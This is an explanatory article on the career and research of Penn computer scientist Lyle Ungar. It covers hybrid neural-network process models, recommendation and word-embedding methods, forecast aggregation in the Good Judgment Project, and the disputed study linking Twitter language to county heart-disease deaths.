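# Lyle Ungar: career, research and public views of a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist

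## From chemical engineering to machine learning at Penn

Lyle H. Ungar is a professor of computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia. His field is machine learning, which means fitting a model to data so that it can predict or classify new cases. People who follow forecasting usually know him from the Good Judgment Project, the Penn team that competed in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, where he worked with the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. People who follow AI are more likely to know his work on language, which covers what social media posts reveal about health and well-being and, more recently, AI tutors and coaches. His degrees, however, are in chemical engineering, and his first journal articles are about rotating drops of liquid and freezing alloys.

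### Training and first posts

Ungar took a BS at Stanford in 1979 and a PhD at MIT in 1984, both in chemical engineering. As a student he spent three summers at a Chevron refinery and one at a Shell research centre in Houston, where he built a computer model of a catalytic cracking plant. These details come from his CV, the fullest record of his career up to 2012. Google and four other companies filed it with a federal court in Virginia in June 2012, when they named him as an expert witness on search engines and filtering in a patent case. Justia's *Defendants' Identification of Expert Witnesses* (2012) reproduces it.

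Penn hired Ungar in 1984 as an assistant professor of chemical engineering, and he has stayed there apart from a sabbatical at Carnegie Mellon in 1999 and a leave at Google in 2007. He added an assistant professorship in computer science in 1987 and became associate professor in both fields in 1990. His CV still lists him at that rank in 2012. Penn's current pages list him as a professor, so he was promoted in 2012 or later.

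The CV does not give the title of his doctoral thesis, but his papers from the period leave little doubt about its subject. His entry in Academic Tree, a crowd-sourced family tree of researchers, lists Robert A. Brown as his adviser from 1979 to 1984. Between 1982 and 1985 Ungar and Brown published a paper on the shape of rotating drops and then a four-part series on directional solidification, which means freezing an alloy from one end under a controlled temperature gradient. The front between solid and melt can stay flat, but under some conditions a flat front is unstable and breaks up into a row of cells, either gradually or suddenly. The mathematical problem is to work out which shapes the front can take and which of them are stable.

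Solidification is hard to simulate because the position of the front between solid and melt must also be solved for. In *Finite Element Methods for Unsteady Solidification Problems Arising in Prediction of Morphological Structure*, Ungar, Ramprasad and Brown (1988) mapped the changing region of solid and melt onto a fixed one, divided that into small elements and solved the equations step by step in time. The paper came out four years after Ungar moved to Penn, so the solidification work continued well after the doctorate.

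His CV also lists publications on AI starting in 1987, the year of the computer science post. The first were about expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. The overlap between his two fields is clearest in his doctoral students' theses. Of the four students who finished in 1989, two wrote on the physics of materials (superconductors and a freezing alloy) and two on machine learning.

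Chemical plants connected Ungar's chemical engineering to his work in AI. A plant needs a controller and a way to detect faults such as a sticking valve, and its physics is only partly known. Around 1990, Ungar's group tried several kinds of AI on these problems, including programs that diagnosed faults from physical principles, and neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, applies a fixed curve to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match known examples.

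### The hybrid model of 1992

Ungar's 1992 paper with his doctoral student Dimitris Psichogios, "A Hybrid Neural Network – First Principles Approach to Process Modeling", best illustrates the move from chemical engineering to machine learning. Their example was a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of growing cells into which an operator slowly feeds nutrient.

An engineer knows a good deal about such a tank without any data. Matter does not appear or vanish, so whatever enters must stay, leave or turn into something else. In a simple version, with X for the concentration of cells, S for the concentration of sugar and V for the volume of liquid, the balances are:

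- dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X
- dS/dt = −μX/Y + (F/V)(S_F − S)
- dV/dt = F

Here F is the rate of feeding, S_F the concentration of sugar in the feed, and Y the mass of cells that grows from a unit of sugar. The first line says that cells multiply and that the incoming liquid dilutes them. Everything in these equations is known or measurable except μ, the growth rate. It depends on conditions in the tank in ways that biologists often cannot write down. So the hybrid model leaves the balances alone and puts a neural network where μ should be. It then runs like this:

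1. The network takes the current state of the tank, such as the concentrations of cells and sugar, and returns an estimate of μ.
2. The balance equations use that estimate to compute the concentrations a short time later.
3. The new concentrations go back into the network, which returns a new μ, and so on to the end of the batch.
4. In training, the modeller compares the predicted concentrations with measured ones. No instrument reads μ directly, but the equations give the effect of a change in μ on each concentration. An error in the concentrations therefore translates into a correction to μ, and from there into a correction to the network's weights.

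Suppose the tank holds 10 litres with 2 grams of cells per litre, the feed runs at 1 litre an hour, and the network estimates the growth rate μ at 0.3 per hour. Growth then adds 0.6 grams per litre per hour and dilution removes 0.2, so the model predicts 2.04 grams per litre after six minutes. If the true figure is 2.02, the estimate of μ was too high, and training lowers it.

A network trained to predict the concentrations directly from few and noisy measurements would tend to fit the noise, and it could predict more cells than the sugar could feed. In the hybrid, a bad estimate of μ still gives wrong concentrations, but they satisfy the mass balances.

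The design has lasted. *Universal Differential Equations Applied to Bioprocesses* (Menard, 2022), a master's research report from the University of Waterloo, calls it a serial hybrid because one model feeds the other. In a parallel hybrid, the machine learning model estimates the physical model's remaining error. Menard's timeline of key hybrid work in biomanufacturing starts in 1992. In the report's simulated tests of a more recent kind of hybrid, predictions got worse when a run started far from the conditions in the training data, since the known equations can do little to correct poor estimates from the network.

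Ungar had worked on that weakness too. Also in 1992, he, J.A. Leonard and M.A. Kramer published a network design that computes its own reliability, and the three hold a patent on such a system. Another of his papers from that year applied neural networks to forecasting short, noisy time series, and in 1995 he wrote the forecasting chapter for a handbook of neural networks. His interest in prediction therefore predates the Good Judgment Project by almost two decades, although these early forecasts came from machines.

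### Films nobody has rated, and the company words keep

During the 1990s, the subjects on Ungar's CV gradually shifted from chemistry to robot grasping and online auctions, and then to documents and customers. The last papers it lists in the journal of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers date from 2000, and one of them is about auctions. Two later papers illustrate the kind of machine learning he moved on to.

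The first concerns recommendations. A website that suggests films usually relies on collaborative filtering, which finds people whose ratings are similar to yours and recommends what they liked. This fails for a new film, which nobody has rated. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) used the film's cast in place of the missing ratings. Andrew Schein and Alexandrin Popescul were Ungar's doctoral students, and the fourth author, David Pennock, worked at the NEC Research Institute.

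Their model supposes that a few hidden tastes, z, connect people to actors. The probability of seeing person p together with actor a is

P(p,a) = Σ_z P(p) P(z|p) P(a|z)

which means: take each taste in turn, multiply how common the person is in the data by how strongly the person holds the taste and how strongly the taste favours the actor, and add up the results. The program learns these numbers from the casts of films that people have already rated. When a new film arrives, it works out from the cast which tastes the film suits, keeping everything else fixed, and then looks for the people who hold those tastes.

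They tested the methods on 943 people and 1,682 films from MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and hid every rating of 331 films. They scored each method by an area that is 0.5 for random guessing and, on the first measure, 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.743 at predicting who had rated a hidden film, and a standard text classifier applied to the casts scored 0.604. But a trivial rule that ranks people only by how many films they have rated scored 0.747.

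The trivial rule does better by recommending everything to the busiest users. When the researchers required the same number of recommendations for each person, its score dropped to 0.5, while the model still scored 0.637. The model did slightly worse than chance (0.478) at predicting whether someone who had seen a film would give it four stars or more, and using each person's average rating worked better than either learning method. This was not very surprising, since the model had trained only on who rated which films. Schein and colleagues concluded that later work using the first measure should always include simple rules like these for comparison.

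The second paper is in natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. A program that works with text needs to represent words as numbers. In *Eigenwords*, Dhillon, Foster and Ungar (2015) computed a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear around it. Paramveer Dhillon did the work as a graduate student at Penn. Dean Foster, a statistician at Wharton, Penn's business school, had been writing papers with Ungar since the 1990s.

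The method starts by going through a large body of text and recording, for each word, the two words to its left and the two to its right. In "I ate green apples yesterday", the word "green" has "I ate" on one side and "apples yesterday" on the other. This gives two enormous tables, W for the words and C for their contexts. A statistical technique called canonical correlation analysis then looks for a weighting a of the words and a weighting b of the contexts that agree as closely as possible, by maximising

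aᵀC_wc b / √(aᵀC_ww a · bᵀC_cc b)

The numerator measures how much words and contexts vary together. The denominator divides out how much each varies by itself, so that very common words do not dominate. The best pair of weightings gives each word its first number, the next best pair gives the second, and so on; the researchers kept 200 numbers per word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers.

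They trained it on a year of Reuters news, about 215 million words and punctuation marks. The nearest neighbours of "Nomura", a Japanese investment bank, were Daiwa, UBS, HSBC, NatWest and BZW, all financial firms. A simpler method without the rescaling gave Chrysler, Sun, Delta, Bre-X and Renault, which are companies but not financial firms. Opposites can be close together because they occur in the same sentences. For example, the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "drop".

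The best version of the method reached a rank correlation of 0.449 with human judgements of how similar 353 pairs of nouns are. Word2vec, a popular neural method, reached 0.430 with the same text and context window. Dhillon and colleagues present this as evidence that simple linear methods can match or beat neural ones. "Match" is the safer word, because the gap is small and the worst of their own four versions scored 0.379. The case for the method rests as much on its speed and the theorems they proved about it as on these scores.

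### Appointments and other roles

The biography on the University of Pennsylvania's *Lyle H. Ungar* page lists his post in computer and information science first, followed by four secondary appointments in other departments. Comparing it with the 2012 CV shows how his affiliations have changed.

| Department | 2012 CV | Current biography |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Information Science | from 1987 | main post |
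| Chemical Engineering | from 1984 | not listed |
| Electrical and Systems Engineering | from 1996 | not listed |
| Operations, Information and Decisions (Wharton; earlier Operations and Information Management) | from 2000 | secondary |
| Genomics and Computational Biology (School of Medicine) | from 2002 | secondary |
| Bioengineering | from 2010 | secondary |
| Psychology | not listed | secondary |

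Ungar's affiliations now include psychology and no longer include chemical engineering. This fits the research he now describes, which covers language processing and explainable AI for psychology, as well as tutors and coaches built on generative AI.

The CV also lists five administrative roles at Penn. Ungar sat on two genomics committees and ran graduate admissions in computer science from 2000 to 2002. He held the other two roles longer. From 1996 to 2004 he directed the Executive Master's in Technology Management, a joint degree of the engineering school and Wharton, and taught its data mining and AI courses. Wharton Executive Education's *Lyle Ungar* describes him as directing the program "for a decade", but the CV's dates span eight years. From 2004 he was associate director of the Penn Center for Bioinformatics, a post the CV still lists in 2012. Wharton's biography names the Institute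 for Biomedical Informatics instead.

His other ties are looser. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, Penn's institute for research on communication and public policy, lists him among its people on its *Lyle H. Ungar* page but states no role. He is linked to Penn's Positive Psychology Center through the World Well-Being Project, a research group that studies well-being through language. The project's *People* page lists him as its principal investigator at Penn.

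Biographies give different figures for his output. Wharton Executive Education credits him with over 400 articles and 11 patents. Its page is undated but probably later than Text By the Bay's conference biography, *Lyle Ungar* (2015), which gives over 200 articles. *Lyle Ungar, PhD*, from CHIBE, Penn's centre for health incentives and behavioural economics, also gives over 400 articles, but lists 10 patents and mentions two dozen PhD students. The patent totals may differ because the sources count different things. His CV has nine entries under patents, two of which have the numbers of published applications, including one for predicting the stock market from text.

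## The Good Judgment Project: experiments and statistical models

The Good Judgment Project used forecasts from people rather than from neural networks, which Ungar had used in the 1990s. Hundreds of volunteers would give different probabilities for the same event, and he and his colleagues had to combine them into one.

### The tournament and its scoring

The project was one of five university teams in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. All the teams answered the same questions, but each recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Over the four years, thousands of Good Judgment volunteers made more than a million forecasts about over 500 events, according to *Improving the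 Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

The project won every year, but it competed against other universities for only two years because IARPA funded no other team from the summer of 2013. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and rival universities by 30% to 70%.

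IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if not). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some papers count only one of the two outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which halves the score.

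A good score takes two different skills. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events: of all the things a forecaster calls 60% likely, about 60% should happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. In the one-outcome version,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here N is the total number of forecasts, and group k contains the n_k forecasts with probability f_k. The fraction of events that happened is o_k in group k and o across all groups. The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third depends only on the events.

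Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, use rain forecasts to show why calibration is not enough. If it rains on 45% of days, a forecaster who says 45% every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, and the formula gives a score of 0.2475. Suppose another forecaster says 80% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and rain follows at exactly those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.1225, which lowers the score to 0.125.

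### What Ungar's role was

Some descriptions call Ungar a co-leader of the project. Others name Tetlock, Mellers and Don Moore of Berkeley as its leaders and list Ungar among a team of about 30. Kokotajlo says Tetlock and Mellers ran it. On his page about the research, *Forecasting and group decision making*, Ungar calls it joint work "with a large team" and names Tetlock and Mellers.

The most specific evidence of Ungar's role is the statement of contributions in the project's 2014 paper on its experiments. According to the statement, Mellers and Tetlock developed the concept and design, and Ungar was one of twelve people who worked on testing, data collection, model building and analysis. He also helped revise the draft.

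His part in the statistics was larger. He is first author of the 2012 paper that compared ways of combining many forecasts into one, known as aggregation. He also co-authored three later papers on the same problem, whose first author was Ville Satopää, a doctoral student in statistics at Wharton. The names after Satopää's are in alphabetical order, so Ungar's last place on all three does not mark him as the senior researcher, as it would in many fields. Satopää and Ungar are the only people named on all three, which is better evidence of Ungar's role. These records support calling him a leader of the work on aggregation, but not a co-leader of the project.

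### Alone, in markets or in teams

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned each forecaster to one of three kinds of training (none, probability or scenario) and one of four ways of working:

- alone;
- alone, but with a view of how other people's forecasts were distributed;
- in a prediction market, where people trade on an event and the price serves as its probability;
- in an online team whose members explained their forecasts to each other.

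*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) reported results for more than 2,000 forecasters. Training improved accuracy, and so did seeing other people's forecasts, although a common worry is that people will anchor on what others think. Ungar and colleagues call teams the "clear winner".

When the researchers simply averaged the team members' forecasts, the prediction markets did better than the teams. The teams won only after the researchers made three adjustments: giving more weight to people with better scores on tests of intelligence, knowledge and personality, discounting old forecasts, and pushing the average away from 50%. The last adjustment, called extremizing, helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. The teams' advantage therefore depended on how their forecasts were combined as well as on their discussions. The teams also worked online and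 at different times, which may have limited the influence of senior or talkative members. The researchers did not compare them with teams that met face to face.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covered the same first year in more detail and added a second. Because the two papers share first-year data, the 2014 results for that year are not a replication. The first year began with 2,246 participants, including 653 market traders whose results the paper leaves out. Across both years, the forecasters answered 199 questions.

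The training took only about 45 minutes. The probability version taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The scenario version taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Both versions improved accuracy over the whole season, but the probability version improved it more. Ungar also commented publicly on the training in 2014.

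For the second year the researchers took the five best forecasters from each of the twelve conditions and put these 60 people in five elite teams. These were the first "superforecasters". The usual description is the top 2%, although 60 out of 2,246 is closer to 3%. The average Brier scores for the second year, on questions open for at least a month, were:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
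|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters did better in their first week than untrained individuals did in their last. Training helped teams little, except midway through the period when a question was open.

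The experiment cannot really show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from the elite teams. The researchers assigned people at random to training and to ordinary teams, but chose elite team members because they were already good forecasters, and no comparable group of top performers remained in ordinary teams. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 in regular teams. The data do show that their first-year success was not mainly luck, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

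Individual forecasters were somewhat overconfident, and more so without training. When they said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters did badly on a question about whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the historical rate, and went lower as months passed without such a death. Then on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The better forecasters scored worse on this question because they had been more confident that no civilian would be killed. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a steady forecast of 15% would earn, and untrained individuals scored 1.31 (lower is better).

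### The logit model

The average of many forecasts can be not extreme enough even when the individual forecasters are overconfident. This would explain why the project gained so much by making the average more extreme.

The project's simplest method for correcting this is the logit model, which Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived and tested. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below, and it has no upper or lower limit. The model supposes that each person's log-odds are the right value shrunk by some common factor, plus random error. The natural correction is to average the log-odds and stretch the result back:

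log(P/(1 − P)) = a × (1/N) Σ log(p_i/(1 − p_i))

Here p_i are the N individual forecasts, P is the combined forecast, and a is the amount of stretching. The researchers estimate a from questions with known answers. When a is 1, the formula just averages the log-odds.

Take three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%:

1. The odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and their logarithms are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39.
2. The average logarithm is 0.88. Converted back, this gives odds of 2.41 (the geometric mean of the three), or a probability of 71%.
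3. With an illustrative a of 2, the average logarithm becomes 1.76. The odds are now 5.81 and the probability is 85%.

The result is higher than any of the three forecasts, which no weighted average could produce. Whether it is better depends on what happens:

| Combined forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (a = 1) | 0.168 | 1.008 |
| 85% (a = 2) | 0.045 | 1.445 |

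Extremizing improves the score by 0.123 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.437 when it does not. It therefore improves the average score only if events like this one happen more than 78% of the time, which would mean the 71% forecast was too low.

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on the project's data, using 69 events and over 1,300 forecasters, and it beat several widely used methods. An online essay, *Aggregating forecasts*, points out that the model's assumptions about how forecasts are distributed did not hold in the real data, but it still beat the mean, the median and some more elaborate rules. The model is also hard to overfit because it has only one number to estimate.

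The 2012 paper used a slightly different method, averaging the probabilities first and then raising the odds to a power of 3 or 4. Transforming each forecast before averaging worked badly there, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. The logit model has the same problem, so anyone using it must first replace such forecasts with values such as 1% or 99%.

Neither formula accounts for time. The typical forecaster made one forecast per question and never updated it, so on any given day most forecasts were old. The 2012 method gave forecasts less weight as they aged, with most of the weight gone within days. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää and colleagues instead modelled the crowd's belief as a hidden quantity that drifts from day to day. They treated each new forecast as a noisy measurement of that quantity, distorted by the over- or underconfidence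 typical of forecasters with the same self-rated expertise. They fitted the model to forecasts from 2,365 people on 166 questions.

The rule that won the tournament averaged forecasts in log-odds, used an estimated value of a, discounted old forecasts and gave extra weight to people with a record of accuracy or effort. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that it beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

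### Why the average is too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a paper Ungar co-wrote, give two explanations.

One is that probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as many as 90. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%. They do not affect the median in this way, and arguably do not affect the mean of the log-odds in this way either.

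The other is that sensible people allow for their own ignorance. Suppose half the group knows enough to say 90%, and the other half knows nothing and says 50%. The mean is 70%, although the group has good evidence for 90%. Even well-informed people forecast a little closer to 50% because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, and nobody allows for other people having seen the rest. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds alike, so in principle comparing the mean with the median helps to separate the two effects.

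The second explanation suggests that the right amount of extremizing depends on who knows what. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), by Satopää, Robin Pemantle (a Penn mathematician) and Ungar, builds a theory on this idea. They criticise the older approach, including the logit model, for treating forecasters as if they all saw the same "true" probability with random noise added, and then correcting the average *ad hoc*. In their theory, people disagree because they have different information or use different parts of it.

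Their example uses a basket with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance of the two-headed coin at 2/3. Suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. But if they watched different flips of the same coin, the coin has landed heads twice and the answer is 4/5. In the logit model, a should be 1 in the first case and exactly 2 in the second, since the odds go from 2 to 4. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only the forecasts can't determine the right value of a.

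The full model treats information as a pool of small pieces of evidence for and against the event. Each of N forecasters sees a fraction δ of the pool and shares a proportion λ of that with any other forecaster, and together they cover a fraction δ′. For an average on a scale much like log-odds, the ideal multiplier varies from case to case around a middle value of

N/(1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′))

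For two forecasters who each see 30% of the evidence, this is 1 if they see the same evidence, 1.5 if half of it overlaps and 2.6 if none does. Large, diverse and expert groups need more extremizing, and people who work closely together need less. Members of the project's own teams shared news articles and arguments, so one value of a may not suit every group.

Satopää and colleagues also proved that, unless all forecasters have the same information, a small push towards the extreme is more likely to help than to hurt. But on about 850 later questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, setting a to 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

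*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for measuring extremeness from the base rate, meaning how often such events normally happen, instead of from 50%. Suppose the average forecast is 30% for a kind of event that happens 10% of the time. The forecasters evidently know something that makes it more likely than usual. The logit model with an a of 2 would cut the forecast to about 16%, back towards the base rate, and so discard most of what they know. In some cases, the average should be made less extreme.

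### Did the project beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about the project is that its top forecasters were about 30% better than intelligence officers with access to classified information. News outlets were repeating it by 2014.

Tetlock's own claim, which Kokotajlo quotes, is more careful. He says that the project "outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by "25 or 30 percent", meaning that its Brier score was that much lower. The traders in that market were professional analysts with classified information, so the comparison is with a market price, not with the analysts' reports or with individual analysts.

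A later comparison by Goldstein and colleagues scored the project's best method at 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market at 0.23. That method was the logit model applied to everyone who gave forecasts directly, and superforecasters were only a small part of that group, so the difference does not compare superforecasters with analysts.

The comparison also mixes a difference in people with a difference in method. An algorithm weighted and extremized the volunteers' forecasts, while a prediction market combined the analysts' forecasts into a price. The project also ran its own prediction market, which was about as accurate as the analysts' market. Tetlock adds that superforecasters beat the project's market by about the same margin. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were aggregated.

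How much is unknown, because nobody has published a test in which analysts gave their probabilities directly and the same algorithm combined them. Other explanations are possible, such as analysts trusting information more because it is secret. The safest reading is that volunteers using public sources did about as well as analysts with secret ones when both traded in markets, and that the project's best method beat both markets. That result is still surprising, but it isn't evidence that amateurs are 30% better than analysts.

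Outperforming the intelligence community's prediction market also does not show that a method outperforms the agencies' finished intelligence. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the intelligence community made negligible use of either its own market or the ACE methods in its reporting. They treat this as a puzzle because both had performed well, though they see crowd forecasts as a complement to traditional analysis, not a replacement for it.

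## Studies of language and well-being, and AI coaches

The psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt and the computer scientist H. Andrew Schwartz co-founded the World Well-Being Project at Penn in 2011. Both have since left Penn, and the project is now a consortium of several universities. Ungar is its principal investigator at Penn. The Computational Social Listening Lab, another Penn group, also calls him a co-director of the project, but neither the lab nor the project calls him a founder.

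### How open-vocabulary analysis works

Psychologists who count words usually start from a list. Someone puts words such as "nose", "hips" and "skin" in a category called "body", and a program counts how often extraverts and introverts use them. The most popular tool of this kind, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), had 64 categories in its 2007 version. Researchers using this method can't find differences in the use of words that the list leaves out.

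Open-vocabulary analysis lets the data show which words and topics go with a trait. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, applied it to Facebook posts. Ungar is the last of the eleven authors. The method has five steps:

1. **Collect posts and questionnaire scores.** Volunteers took a personality test through a Facebook application and agreed to share their status updates. The researchers kept English speakers under 65 who had given their age and gender and written at least 1,000 words. That left about 75,000 people and 309 million words.
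2. **Count words and topics.** A program counts every word, and every phrase of two or three words that occur together much more often than chance would explain. It drops anything that fewer than 1% of people use, which left 24,530 words and phrases, and divides each count by the person's total. Another program sorts words into topics according to which ones turn up in the same messages. One of the 2,000 topics consists of the days of the week, although nobody told the program what a day is.
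3. **Correlate each one with the trait.** Every word, phrase and topic gets its own regression, trait = β × (use of the word) + γ₁ × age + γ₂ × gender + error. The number β measures how strongly the word goes with the trait among people of the same age and gender. Without those two controls, "homework" might seem to go with a trait merely because teenagers score high on it.
4. **Correct for many comparisons.** In 20,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 words would pass by luck alone. The researchers therefore divided a stricter threshold, 0.001, by the number of tests. With 20,000 tests, a word passes only if chance would produce so strong a link less than once in 20 million tries.
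5. **Predict people left out.** The researchers fitted a model on 75% of the volunteers and used it to predict the traits of the other 25%.

A person's use of a topic in step 2 is a weighted sum over all the words the person wrote:

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

This kind of analysis requires large samples. When Schwartz and colleagues searched random samples of their data for words that men and women use at different rates, they found none with 50 people, 7 with 500, and 1,489 with 5,000. They recommend word lists when the sample is small or the researcher already has a specific theory to test.

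### Personality, age and gender on Facebook

Many of the results were what anyone would guess. Extraverts wrote "party" and introverts wrote "computer". People who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and low, wrote "depressed" and "sick of". Others were less obvious, such as the introverts' interest in Japanese cartoons. Predictions for the volunteers left out of the fitting were better than with LIWC on every trait:

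| Trait | LIWC | Words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (share correct) | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The personality correlations are good for this field, but the model accounts for only 10% to 18% of the differences between people (the correlations squared). That is enough to study groups but far too little to judge a job applicant. The volunteers were also young, with an average age of 23.

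Emotionally stable people wrote more about sports, holidays and church. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that an active life might make people more stable, but it is equally possible that stable people are more likely to join teams. Ungar told The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, "We don't know whether it's causal or coincidental".

### Tweets and heart disease

The project's most disputed study compares counties instead of people. In *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality*, Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) took 826 million tweets from 2009 and 2010 and used the locations in people's profiles to match 148 million of them to 1,347 US counties. They compared each county's language with its death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which plaque builds up in the arteries. Eichstaedt led the work, and the paper credits Ungar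 with critical revisions to the draft.

Counties with more angry words had more deaths (a correlation of 0.17), and counties with more words of engagement had fewer (−0.16). The researchers also combined all the language into one model and tested it on counties that had not been used to train it. Its predictions correlated 0.42 with the actual death rates, compared with 0.36 for a model built from ten standard factors, including income, smoking, diabetes and obesity. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

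It is surprising that this works, since most Twitter users are too young to die of heart disease. Eichstaedt and colleagues wrote that "the people tweeting are not the people dying" and proposed that young people's tweets reflect conditions that the whole community shares. Ungar told the Association for Psychological Science that the language may be the "drying out of the wood" rather than the "spark", and that it "may reveal places to intervene". Such a marker can help a health department choose where to act but not what to do there, because getting people to tweet more cheerfully might not reduce heart disease.

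Brown and Coyne (2018), in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, went back to the same data and reproduced the published numbers, but they doubted the interpretation. Their best-known test replaced heart disease with suicide, which ought to depend more directly on a community's state of mind. Most of the pattern vanished or reversed. They also split the counties into a northern and a southern half:

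| Words | Heart disease, all counties | Heart disease, north | Heart disease, south | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Negative emotions | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Disengagement | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Positive emotions | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Engagement | −0.16 | −0.19 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

(The north and south figures control for income and education; the others do not.)

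Several of their other objections concern the quality of the data:

- Doctors blamed this kind of heart disease for 1.6% of deaths in one large county and 26% in another. Some of that gap probably reflects how doctors fill in death certificates.
- A few people can dominate a small county. One swear word and its variants appeared 9 times in the tweets from a county in Washington State and 9,271 times in those from a county in New York with less than twice the population.
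- Eichstaedt and colleagues dropped "love" from their list of positive-relationship words, because people mostly used it about things, but kept "hate" in the negative list. When Brown and Coyne dropped "hate" as well, the link between negative-relationship words and heart disease disappeared.

The original team, including Ungar, replied with a paper in 2018. Eichstaedt also reviewed the critique for the journal PeerJ. He argued in *Response to Rebuttal Letter* that suicide is a poor comparison because it is more common in rural and high-altitude counties, and its links with Twitter language mostly disappear after controlling for both factors. A survey measure of poor mental health does show the same pattern as heart disease. Noise in the data should also make it harder to predict unseen counties. Brock (2018) reports in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?* that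 the team repeated the analysis on a larger, newer set of tweets, and that language again beat a model based on demographic measures.

PeerJ's editor sided partly with Eichstaedt. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2018), the editor made Brown and Coyne change the critique's main conclusion and its original title, which began "No Evidence That Twitter Language Reliably Predicts Heart Disease". But one of the other reviewers wrote that the critique had made them doubt that the original finding was as robust as the 2015 paper claimed.

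The prediction seems to hold up, since a model that had fitted only random noise would not reach 0.42 on unseen counties. The psychological explanation is much weaker. If angry communities were bad for the heart, one would expect to see the effect in Georgia as well as in Ohio, and the north–south split is harder to explain away than the suicide result. Errors in death certificates also hurt prediction only if they are random. Eichstaedt and colleagues divided the counties at random, so the model could have been trained on one county and tested on its neighbour. It could then have used regional vocabulary to predict regional habits of filling in death certificates.

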